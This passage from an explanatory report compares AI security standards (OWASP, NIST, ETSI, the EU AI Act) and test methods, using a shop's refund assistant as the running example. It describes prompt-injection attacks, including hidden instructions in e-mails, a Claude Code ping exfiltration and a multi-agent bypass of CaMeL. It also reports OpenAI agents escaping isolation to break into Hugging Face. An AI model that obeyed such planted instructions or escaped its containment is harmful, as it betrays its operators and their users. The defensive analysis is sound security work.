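### Consistency in practice

Most writing about the AISVS so far is advice. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) presents it as a tool for reviewing designs, so that teams consider security requirements before they have code to test. Beard suggests starting with the systems that matter most, mapping them against the standard by level, and turning the results into evidence for auditors and customers. He also warns against treating the standard as an annual checklist. He does not report results from using it to assess a product.

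The workload may put smaller companies off. To cover the whole refund assistant, a shop would have to check the 191 requirements as well as the ASVS, and most of NCC Group's clients already use only a small part of the ASVS.

*AI Security Priorities*, from July 2026, lists OWASP's guidance among standards and frameworks that have multiplied while organisations and regulators "still lack practical ways to verify" compliance. Two teams could test Komenda's claim that people can evaluate the AISVS consistently by separately marking the same assistant against Level 2, publishing every verdict, and calculating how far they agreed beyond chance. They would probably agree on whether the software rejects a malformed refund request and whether the keys are as new as the schedule requires, but they would find it much harder to agree on an item worded like the draft's one on guardrails.

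## Government control catalogues, standards and law

OWASP's checklists are voluntary, but an official list can acquire legal force. US federal agencies must work from NIST's catalogue of security controls, and in the European Union a company can show that it has obeyed the law by following the right standard. Official bodies in both places are now extending these systems to cover AI, though much of this work is still in draft.

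### NIST's overlays

The catalogue is called SP 800-53, and its controls range from staff permissions to the voltage of the power supply. NIST is preparing "overlays" for AI rather than a second catalogue. In an overlay, NIST selects controls from SP 800-53, modifies them where necessary, adds guidance, and can fill in values that the catalogue leaves blank.

The most detailed text so far is an outline that NIST (2026) issued for a workshop in January. It covers predictive AI, meaning models that produce forecasts or scores. Its two examples are predicting when machines will need repair and screening job applicants' résumés. Later volumes will cover generative AI, agents and the developers of AI systems. NIST planned to release public drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. But the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence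 Systems* (NIST, 2026), was updated on 20 October and lists nothing newer than the January outline. The update concerns the project's name, because an executive order now has agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

The outline covers 11 controls in detail and lists 48 more as candidates. It assumes that the organisation already applies NIST's standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance. Five of the 11 are in that set and six are additions. NIST adds guidance to all 11 and fills in a blank value in one, but does not change the wording of any requirement.

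The control with the filled-in blank is RA-05, on scanning for vulnerabilities:

| | RA-05 |
|---|---|
| Basic duty | The organisation monitors its systems for vulnerabilities and scans them |
| When, in the general catalogue | A blank: "organization-defined frequency and/or randomly in accordance with organization-defined process" |
| When, in the AI outline | At deployment, after "significant AI model or pipeline changes", and at intervals that the organisation bases on its own risk assessment |
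| What a tester would check | Whether the dates of the scans match the records of deployments and changes, and whether the risk assessment supports the interval |

NIST may word the control differently for generative systems, but the refund assistant still shows what the new text adds. Suppose the shop launches the assistant on 1 March, switches to a new model on 10 May and rewrites the instructions on 3 June. It chose "every six months" for the scan frequency the original control leaves blank, so it scans on 1 March and 1 September. A tester would mark the control as met under the general catalogue but not under the AI version, because the shop didn't scan when it changed the model.

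The rewritten instructions are harder to judge, because two testers could disagree about whether the change was "significant". In guidance on another control, CM-04, NIST warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. The shop often cannot know whether a change is significant until it has run the tests that a significant change is supposed to trigger. It could avoid the disagreement by treating every change to the model, instructions or tools as significant, which is practical if the tests run overnight.

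The tester also needs to know what the scan looks for. NIST's guidance on RA-05 mentions machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries and model files, which an ordinary scanner can compare with lists of known flaws. The shop would then meet the control on schedule, even though the e-mail about the manager's approval would still result in refunds.

One of the 11 controls, SI-03(08), concerns unauthorised commands. NIST suggests that software should check incoming data for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". Such a check can spot `'' OR 1=1` in an order number but not a polite false claim, which contains no command. The comparison suits a model that predicts repairs from sensor readings better than one that reads letters, so carrying it over unchanged into the volume on generative AI would be a mistake. NIST does give a good reason for recording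 commands even when they cannot run: an attacker can use the system's response to refine the next attempt.

The outline comes closest to a requirement on behaviour in SA-15(01), which covers quality metrics. NIST expects organisations not to deploy a model that fails to meet their metrics, which can include resilience against known types of attack. The organisation chooses both the metric and the pass mark, so the shop could require its 1,170 clean runs before launch, while a less careful shop could require only ten.

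### The European baseline standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has gone further than NIST and finished a standard specifically for AI. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) started as a technical specification in April 2025 and became a European Standard on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard has 13 principles, covering design through to disposal, and each contains numbered provisions that use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

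Under provision 5.1.2-2, the one most relevant to hostile e-mails, developers and operators "shall ensure that AI systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", along with unexpected inputs and system failure. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which covers the e-mail about the manager's approval. This is a requirement about behaviour, but ETSI does not specify the type of attacker, the number of attempts or the acceptable rate of successful attacks.

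ETSI cannot have used "withstand" to mean resisting every attack, because provision 5.1.3-4 acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after organisations apply controls. Probably no language model connected to a mailbox would meet that requirement. But if "withstand" means making a reasonable effort, nearly every system with a filter passes. Testers could also interpret "designed and implemented" differently, with one looking for defences in the design documents and another attacking the running system.

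Other provisions are easier to assess. Provision 5.2.4-1.2, for example, prescribes a specific mechanism. Developers must publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, for each model component they hand to others. The recipient recalculates the hash, and any difference shows that the file has changed. Two testers will get the same result, but a shop that rents its model from a provider over the internet never receives a file to check.

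Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to test every system as part of a security assessment before releasing it. A supplier whose assistant failed on half the hostile e-mails would still have met this provision, which only requires that the assistant be tested.

Provision 5.1.3-2 requires developers who find a threat they cannot resolve to tell the system's operators, who must in turn tell its users. This fits the state of the technology better than a general demand to withstand attacks. No model supplier has a defence against prompt injection equivalent to the prepared statement, so the shop should receive a warning about it and can then decide how much the assistant may do. A tester can ask to see the warning. It could be boilerplate, although ETSI recommends a detailed description of the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it.

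ETSI planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformance with such provisions. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a January 2026 article by the British trade association techUK, traces the standard to guidelines from British and American security agencies and a British government code of practice. It also reports that ETSI was still developing the companion. The requirements therefore came out before the instructions for assessing them, whereas the ASVS item on SQL injection needs few such instructions.

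ETSI has published a more general method, TS 104 008, for checking systems that keep changing. Announcing it on 27 January, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for such systems, and proposed automated, continuous assessment against measurable metrics. This would suit the refund assistant, whose supplier may change the model at any time. But someone still has to choose the metrics, and continuous assessment would be almost worthless if it only checked every hour that the assistant had blocked all known attack phrases.

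A further ETSI report, TR 104 159, will apply the baseline to generative AI. Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* lists the report's subjects as deepfakes, false information, confidentiality and copyright, with "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. Of these, confidentiality matters most for the refund assistant.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. An assistant that handles a shop's refunds is very unlikely to qualify, but a system that screens applicants for the shop's warehouse jobs normally would.

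Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. Robustness here mostly concerns failures that happen without an attacker. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and developers of systems that continue to learn must deal with feedback loops. NIST's recruitment example has such a loop, because the organisation updates the model after interviews and hires. If the model wrongly rejects everyone from one college, nobody from that college is hired, so the new data contains no evidence of the mistake.

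Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, concerns outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack. An attacker might corrupt the records the applicant screener learns from, tamper with a model the provider built it on, write a résumé that tricks it into giving a high score, or extract past applicants' details from it.

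The duty is hard to apply because it depends heavily on what counts as "appropriate". Before selling the screener, the provider has to assess whether it conforms to the law, and for recruitment systems the provider normally does this itself. A national authority can later disagree and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Without criteria that both sides can check, the provider can't know in advance whether 2 per cent of hostile résumés getting through is appropriate, and authorities in two countries may judge the same product differently. A cautious company might then keep a good system off the market while a careless one declares its own system compliant. Because such measures are lacking, Article 15 of the Act directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

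EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. A provider can choose another route but has to justify it. If the standards are not ready, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption.

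The European Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to support Article 15(5). CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the text of May 2026, which a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote at the Commission's request. The committee promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. If it succeeds, the standard will give providers criteria that the wording of the Act doesn't.

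Two of the draft's principles limit that promise. Under Principle 3, a provider that cannot reasonably use a particular technique may use another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Under Principle 4, the measures aim at appropriate resilience and do not guarantee protection against all attacks. Both limits are realistic about the technology, but an assessor will sometimes have to judge the quality of a written justification, and two assessors can disagree about that as easily as about what "appropriate" means.

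The draft deals with five groups of threats (corrupted training data, tampered model components, deceptive inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model) and sorts the measures against each by the five verbs in Article 15(5). About 11 pages cover these groups, and about one page covers threats specific to generative models, including language models. The clause on testing has headings for the right subjects, which are choosing relevant attacks, stating what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. But the acceptance criteria are on a single page with several other clauses, so they are unlikely to include numerical limits for many kinds of system.

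If the shop chose to follow the standard, it would also have trouble applying some of the definitions to the refund assistant. The committee defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which describes altered pixels better than an e-mail. It defines prompt injection separately, as an attack that uses instructions to influence a system contrary to its intended use. The injection is direct if the attacker gives the instructions to the system and indirect if they arrive in other data, such as the gift message on an order. This definition, like the shop's own ban on following instructions, may not cover the false claim about the manager's approval.

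Progress has been slow. The draft was due to go out for comment on 27 August 2025 but went out on 7 May 2026, according to its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The entry also lists the draft as not harmonised, so following it does not yet give anyone a presumption of conformity. The German standards institute's listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that public comments in Germany closed on 15 July 2026, less than 17 months before the first high-risk duties start. In that time the committee has to deal with the comments and get the text approved, and the Commission has to accept it.

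Companies that can't wait for the harmonised standards have only informal help. For example, the *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, is meant to help companies show conformity in the meantime, but it is not legally binding.

### An earlier standard for generative applications

Before these official projects, the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), an international non-governmental body, published a test standard for generative systems. Its *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* came out in April 2024, two years before OWASP released version 1.0 of the AISVS. Its stated aim was to give developers tests for each layer of an application built on a language model.

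In the conference talk *Building Guardrails for Generative AI*, Ken Huang (2024), one of the standard's developers, listed the layers, which include the choice of base model, the databases the system retrieves text from, prompt processing, further training, response handling, agents, and security while the system runs. Huang said the standard sets out specific testing methods and expected results for each layer.

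This is the format of a traditional checklist item, and it works well for some of those layers. An account without permission should get nothing from the database, whatever the application is for. But to test how prompts are processed, the tester would again need the shop's own refund policy. In July 2025, the academy followed with a standard for testing a single AI agent while it runs, according to TechNode Global's *WDTA Sets a New Global Benchmark for Single AI Agent Safety Testing* (2025).

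### Prescribing measures or outcomes

These documents mix two kinds of rule, often on the same page. Prescriptive rules specify an action, such as publishing a hash or scanning after a change of model, while outcome rules specify a result, such as withstanding attacks, and leave the method to the provider.

Prescriptive rules are cheap to audit, and they give small companies certainty because a provider can work through the list before a sale and know whether it complies. But a provider can comply by producing paperwork without showing that its system is secure. ETSI's provision 5.2.3-2, for example, lets an operator use a poorly documented or poorly secured model if it can justify the decision in writing, perhaps because no other supplier offers one. The operator must also assess the risk and add mitigating controls, but nobody has to show that these controls work. Prescribing a technical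 measure does not guarantee that it works either, as Nasr and colleagues showed with filters.

Paperwork can still improve security. ETSI recommends that developers record the web address of each page they train on and the date they collected it. If someone later discovers that an attacker had planted false text on a page, the developer can check whether it used the corrupted version. ETSI notes that poisoned data is likely to be discovered only after training, if at all, and by then a developer without these records might have no practical way to check.

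The case for outcome rules is that they address what people care about and do not go out of date when techniques change. A rule that the applicant screener must resist manipulation would also cover attacks that nobody had thought of when the law passed. But the provider chooses how to test the screener, and can choose weak attacks, few attempts or a lenient judge. If an outcome rule does not specify a measure, certification can therefore also rest on paperwork, in this case a test report that nobody else can interpret.

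The lack of agreed measures counts more against the present outcome rules than against the approach itself. A standard can fix how providers measure and report without setting one limit for every system. It could require them to state the attacker's knowledge and budget, the number of attempts, the rule for success and the upper bound on the failure rate. NIST's draft AI 800-2 already gives such guidance for benchmarks in general. Providers of high-risk systems could report the results in the system's instructions, which under Article 13 of the AI Act must include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested it. Regulators could then set limits for particular uses, or ask the provider to defend its own limit in an assurance case, a written argument with evidence for each claim.

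This would cost more than a list of documents. Skilled people would have to adapt at least some of the attacks to the product, and a small company may struggle to pay for that after every significant change. ETSI recommends independent testers but does not require them. The expense is easier to justify for applicant screening than for £80 refunds, because rejected applicants can seldom tell that someone else's résumé tricked the system, and they had no say in whether the employer used the system.

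## Checking limits placed outside the model

Adapting attacks to a product and repeating them after every change is expensive for a shop whose refunds are mostly for £80 jackets. It is cheaper to assume that someone has already tricked the assistant and check how much damage it could do. Ordinary code can limit that damage, so the tester can return to checklist items with a clear pass or fail.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to or threaten the worker, so the employer sets rules, expects some of the lies to work, and uses ordinary software to limit refunds. OpenAI recommends giving a model the same controls that a person in that job would have. It reports that filters on incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising such an attack is as hard as recognising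 a lie.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security firms, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Separate software, called a reference monitor, checks each action the model requests against a written policy before allowing or refusing it. If the monitor refuses a forbidden request, security has not failed, whatever led the model to make the request.

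### Four limits on the refund assistant

The shop started placing limits outside the model when it had the payment service check dates, cards and prices. To test such limits, the tester replaces the model with a script that can make any request the assistant's account allows. The script can do whatever a manipulated model could do, so she doesn't need to trick the model with hostile e-mails.

| Checklist item | Test | Expected result |
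|---|---|---|
| **Cap.** The service pays out at most £1,000 a day at the assistant's request | After 11 refunds of £80 on different orders, send two more at the same moment | The service pays one and declines the other, for a total of £960 |
| **Original card.** Refunds go only to the card used to pay for the order | Add another card to a request; use the assistant's account to change the card on an order | The service rejects the request, and the database refuses the change |
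| **Separation.** The model that reads e-mails cannot call tools, and passes only an order number and item numbers to the part that can | Have the script pass on a tool call, a sentence about the manager, and another customer's order number | The software rejects all three |
| **Approval.** Once refunds on one order exceed £100 in total, a member of staff must approve them | Request £60 twice on a £150 order; try to approve the second request from the assistant's account | The service pays the first £60, holds the second and refuses the approval |

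The first test sends two requests at the same time to check for the timing flaw in Yardeni's password service. The approval item totals refunds by order because otherwise the assistant could split a large refund into small ones. A reviewer also has to read the code to confirm that no payment can bypass these checks.

These items are as easy to judge as the one on SQL injection. Two testers will get the same results, no judge has to interpret a reply, and a developer whose code fails an item can fix it and show that it passes. The results also remain valid if the supplier changes the model, because the tests don't involve the model.

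The shop also learns the most it can lose, which an attack success rate does not measure. If the checks work, an attacker who fully controls the assistant can take at most £1,000 a day. If someone reviews the refunds every Friday, the shop can lose at most £7,000 before anyone notices.

Separation makes the shop less flexible. The part that issues refunds no longer receives the customer's reasons, so it cannot make an exception for a parcel that arrived damaged. The shop could add a yes-or-no field for damage. Customers could still write in their own words, and the reading model would fill in the field for them.

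### What a manipulated assistant can still do

An attacker could still get 12 refunds of £80 a day for jackets that customers have kept. Each refund is within the limits, and only the pattern is suspicious. For this reason, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues that security depends on an agent's behaviour over time and cannot be judged one action at a time. The shop could add limits per customer and per month. The attacker could also use up the daily cap by lunchtime, making honest customers wait, and a lower cap would make this easier.

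The reading model can also pass on a value that is permitted but wrong. It might give the item number for the shoes when the customer wanted to return the jacket, and the software would accept it because both items are on her order. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes such an agent as a confused deputy, which an attacker can exploit without stealing a password or breaking into anything.

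Finally, limits on payments do not stop the assistant from writing harmful replies. It could promise a refund that the service will decline, link to a fake payment page, or tell a customer that a heater with a scorched plug is safe to use. The shop can prevent some harmful replies with further limits. For example, if the software gives the model only the sender's own records, the model cannot reveal another customer's address.

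### Six designs for resisting prompt injection

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a principle similar to the separation item. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action that does harm. They describe six ways to arrange this:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
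|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which listed action it picks |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | What goes into those calls, such as the text of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
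| Dual model | One model uses tools but never sees untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | The values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | The search or action that the message started |

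Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend agents with one narrow job. They work through ten cases, including a furniture shop's chatbot that can file returns. They suggest that customers supply their login details before the chatbot acts, so that nobody can return someone else's order. In all ten cases they analyze designs and do not test attacks on working products.

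### CaMeL step by step

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) combines the fourth and fifth patterns and adds labels to the data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how CaMeL works.

CaMeL starts from a request by a trusted user. The refund assistant has no such user, because its requests come from customers, so the shop would have to write a standing request such as "Refund the items that this e-mail asks for." A first model, called the privileged model, sees this request and descriptions of the tools, but not the e-mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

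```
wanted = read("Which order and items?", email)
order = look_up(wanted.order)
refund(order, wanted.items)
```

The interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. At the first line it passes the e-mail to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an order number and a list of items. The sentence about the manager may cause this model to return the wrong values, but it cannot add a line to the program. If the program contains an "if", the e-mail may affect which branch runs, but both branches were written before the e-mail was read. This resembles the prepared statement on the balance page.

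The interpreter also labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which. The order number in this program is labeled as coming from the customer's e-mail. Someone has to choose the labels, which is easy to get wrong. For example, if the shop labels everything from its own database as trusted, a customer's gift message stored there counts as trusted too.

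Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that receives the name of the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call. The shop's policy for `refund` could deny a refund for any order that does not belong to the sender or that arrived more than 30 days ago. A policy for outgoing e-mail could deny any message containing data that the recipient may not read.

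Nikolaou and colleagues note that these policies apply to one call at a time, so they cannot easily express a rule about the whole run, such as one requiring an assistant that promises a refund to issue it. *CaMeLoT* therefore adds a step that checks the program against such rules before running it. The check is conservative, so it can block some safe programs.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools. The version described in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) has 97 ordinary tasks in four settings: office work (e-mail, calendar and files), banking, the chat service Slack, and travel booking. It also has 35 attacker goals, which testers hide as instructions in the data that the tools return. Pairing each goal with every task in the same setting gives 949 attack cases.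 Testers report how often attacks succeed and how often the agent completes the user's task.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in its original tests, with comparable task performance. Later tests by other teams support the claim about attacks but not the one about task performance. In *Kairos* (2026), switching on CaMeL's policies cut the share of successful attacks on one agent from 28.3 to 0.4 per cent, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 87.0 to 40.4 per cent. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped the attack in all 629 attack cases but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Both papers present rival defences, so their teams may have put less effort into making CaMeL work well.

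Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's policies halved its task success in the banking setting. With the policies off, CaMeL still protects the program from the e-mail but no longer checks the values. A buyer comparing two CaMeL results would need to know whether the policies were on in each test.

Some of CaMeL's security also comes from agents doing very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports 5,581 attack cases in which an agent running CaMeL served neither the attacker nor the user. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then stopped. The test used a single model, which often failed to produce a program that CaMeL could run. An assistant that refuses every request is secure in the same way, so CaMeL should also be held to the companion requirement on usefulness.

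Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped develop CaMeL, trace most of the lost tasks to the requirement that the privileged model write the whole program before it sees any data. The model therefore cannot add a step when a result requires one. In their tests on a different set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. This loss may therefore shrink as models improve. It may also be larger for jobs that are longer than AgentDojo's. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo make about five tool calls on average, while programs for operating a computer through its screen make about 41.

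AgentDojo also provides little evidence of how well the strongest models resist attacks on their own. GPT-5.5 withstood all 949 attacks without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks could still succeed. This limitation matters less for CaMeL than for a defence based on training, because the case for CaMeL rests mainly on the rules its interpreter enforces, which a reviewer can read.

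### Gaps in the enforcing code

A reviewer may find mistakes in these limits. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's labels can miss a leak. When a program changes a variable because of a secret, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. But a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, and CaMeL leaves that variable marked as public. They also find that CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop outside the interpreter's control, and an attacker could learn one more bit of a secret from each retry.

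Combining several protected agents can create another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without policies, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. They also hid an instruction in the applicant database to e-mail the data to an outside address. The first agent read the database safely, and the second pasted the result into its instructions to the third. The third treated all of this text as its user's request and sent the e-mail.

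They fix this by passing instructions and untrusted values between agents separately, and by having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, none of the 949 attacks succeeded on any of the five models, compared with an average of 0.2 per cent when each agent had only its own protection. Garby and colleagues likewise built an interpreter whose handling of labels they could prove correct. Both are complete fixes, as the prepared statement is.

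Real products have had simpler gaps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines 11 attacks on products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and finds that in all of them information could flow where it should not. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, for example, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly let `ping` run without approval. An instruction hidden in a file could make the tool read a secret key and include it in the name of a server to ping. Looking up that name sent the key to the attacker. The paper argues, in hindsight and without a test, that established security principles could have prevented such attacks.

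Limits placed outside the model need to cover indirect routes as well as direct ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation through a shared service for downloading software, which could reach the internet on their behalf, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some people object that a capable model will get round any limit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the escape does not show containment to be impossible, because the isolation had failed to cover an indirect route. The shop would make the same mistake if it let the assistant edit the delivery dates that the refund check relies on.

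### Who writes the policy

A general-purpose agent gets a different job with every request, so a fixed policy will be too strict for some jobs and too loose for others. Many of the rules people care about are also hard to turn into code. Before a program can enforce "do not share sensitive data", someone has to define "sensitive". A language model could write a policy for each request, but the tester would then have to check whether somebody could manipulate that model.

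*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem, but argues that written policies are still worth having. People can read them and check for mistakes, and a stricter version keeps every earlier prohibition in force, which retraining a model does not guarantee. The problem is much smaller for an agent with one job. The shop already had a refund policy before it had an assistant, and a programmer can encode most of it in an afternoon.

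### Approvals granted by habit

Human approval may not catch everything the policy leaves out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, though they did not measure this. They add that even a careful person may miss data hidden in an e-mail as invisible characters.

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested an approval layer on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands on its user's computer, using 47 attack scenarios and six models. Depending on the model, the system stopped 17 to 83 per cent of the attacks without the layer and 19 to 92 per cent with it. The layer uses 35 patterns and a judgement of intent to decide which commands are risky enough to need approval, so it has to recognise a dangerous command before anyone can refuse it. The shop's rule avoids this problem because it depends only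 on the sum, which a program can always recognise.

To help staff review refund requests well, the shop should also show them the order record and the amount, because a manipulated assistant could write a misleading summary. A higher approval threshold would give staff fewer requests to read and more time for each, but larger refunds would go through without review.

The item in the table tests only whether the service waits for approval. To find out whether staff pay attention, the tester could run another statistical test, slipping forbidden requests in among the real ones. If staff refuse 59 in a row, she can conclude that they miss fewer than 5 per cent, at least for similar requests and while staff are as alert as they were that week.

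### Harm in the text itself

The advice about the heater passes every check described so far, because the assistant is allowed to answer the customer who asked. Developers can limit text too, but this takes away more of the assistant's usefulness. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their leaflets, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest letting the model choose passages from the leaflet and showing the user only those. The chatbot then cannot invent advice, and a tester can check automatically that every sentence it shows is in the leaflet.

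Restricting a chatbot to quoted passages makes its answers less flexible, and a user can still manipulate which passages it chooses, for example so that it leaves out a warning. If the shop restricted its assistant to passages from the heater's manual, a program could confirm that each passage was genuine, but someone would still have to judge whether the assistant had left out the one about damaged plugs.

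## Testing against objectives and arguing from the evidence

Suppose someone posts a product review claiming that scorched plugs are normal on the shop's heater. The refund assistant retrieves the review and tells a worried customer to keep using her heater. A traditional penetration tester might report nothing, because nobody stole a password, ran code on the shop's servers or opened a file without permission.

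Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that testers should count this as a penetration. They define penetration of an AI system as an attacker getting it to violate a stated objective through a route that is feasible under a stated threat model. The objective here might be that the assistant never tells a customer to use a damaged appliance. Breaking into the server still counts as one of several possible routes. If the assistant gives the same advice with no attacker involved, the shop has a quality problem rather than a penetration. A tester who had to alter the model's weights to produce the advice has not shown that attackers who can only post reviews could do the same.

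### An assistant that sorts security alerts

Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate their workflow with an assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts watch a company's network for break-ins. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up related information on the web and recommends a severity rating for each incident. It needs an analyst's approval for destructive actions, but it influences which incidents the analysts look at, so an attacker would want it to dismiss alerts about their intrusion.

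The tester starts with the objective, which must be more specific than "the assistant should be trustworthy" to be testable. Allahbakhsh and colleagues require that the assistant never downgrade, close or fail to escalate a high-severity incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.

Next, the tester works out which of the model's behaviours affect that objective. The severity rating obviously does, but so do the choice of evidence for the summary and any changes to the incident's ticket. A wrong rating may do no harm if a later check catches it, but even a slightly misleading summary can do a lot of harm if the analyst reads nothing else.

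The tester then looks for ways the attacker can influence this behaviour. The attacker has no account, cannot see the assistant's instructions and cannot change the model. But he writes much of the text that the assistant reads, including file names, e-mail headers and any web page on a domain he has registered. He might make one of these pages look like a notice about a software update and include an instruction for automated systems to treat related alerts as false alarms.

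Before running anything, the tester decides what will count as a failure. In the example, the assistant fails if it does any of the following:

- rates the incident below the threshold for escalation
- leaves relevant signs of a break-in out of the summary
- recommends closing the incident despite evidence of a break-in
- starts or recommends a procedure without escalation when the criteria for escalation are met
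- cites the attacker's text as authority for a lower rating

To run the scenario, the tester first gives the assistant a known high-severity alert without the attacker's text and confirms that the assistant escalates it. Then she adds the text and repeats the test many times, recording the model version, the settings and everything the assistant retrieved. She should run the version without it equally often for comparison, as with the e-mail about the manager's approval.

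The report has to connect everything from what the attacker could do to the objective that failed, and give the number of trials and the success rate. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject "the model was fooled" as a finding because it leaves out how the attacker reached the model and what harm followed.

Conventional security teams routinely agree on the scope and threat model before red-teaming, in which people simulate attackers to help a system's defenders. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming, none of which reported this preparatory stage. None of the 69 papers on conventional red-teaming recorded an attack on an AI component. Sinha and colleagues want the two communities to work together. Others object that AI differs so much from ordinary software that conventional security would impose the wrong structure on a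 field that is still changing quickly.

### Five verdicts, and who chooses the objective

The workflow allows five verdicts, which suits varying outputs better than "met" and "not met". Applied to the refund assistant, with the objective that the shop pays no refund its policy forbids, they might look like this:

| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A hostile e-mail repeatedly gets a late refund paid |
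| Conditional penetration | The e-mail works only when the order carries a gift message |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The assistant requests the late refund, but the payment service declines it |
| Model failure unrelated to security | The assistant misreads a date, and the tester finds no way for an attacker to cause it |
| No penetration observed | None of the scenarios worked |

The result in the third row depends on how the shop worded its objective. If the shop had written that the assistant must not *request* a forbidden refund, the same log would count as a confirmed penetration. A supplier could also choose an objective that its product already meets, such as never refunding more than £10,000, and truthfully report that nobody had penetrated it.

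The proposal therefore moves much of the specification problem into the choice of objectives. Allahbakhsh and colleagues largely accept this. They call objectives contextual and "partly normative", and ask for research into how to write them in testable form. Some of the problem remains even after the objective is fixed. A program can check whether a rating fell below the threshold, but a person has to decide whether the evidence for a downgrade was "sufficient" or a missing detail "relevant". The tester avoids part of this difficulty by building a scenario around an alert whose severity she already knows, but that doesn't help with alerts in everyday use, whose correct severity nobody knows yet.

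Moving the problem is still useful because the choice belongs to the owner, who must write it down before the test under this workflow. A buyer who reads "never more than £10,000" can then see that the test was lax.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe how to run the alert test but report no trials of it, so they offer no evidence that two teams following the workflow would reach the same verdict, or that the method finds failures that other tests miss.

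### Claims, evidence and doubts

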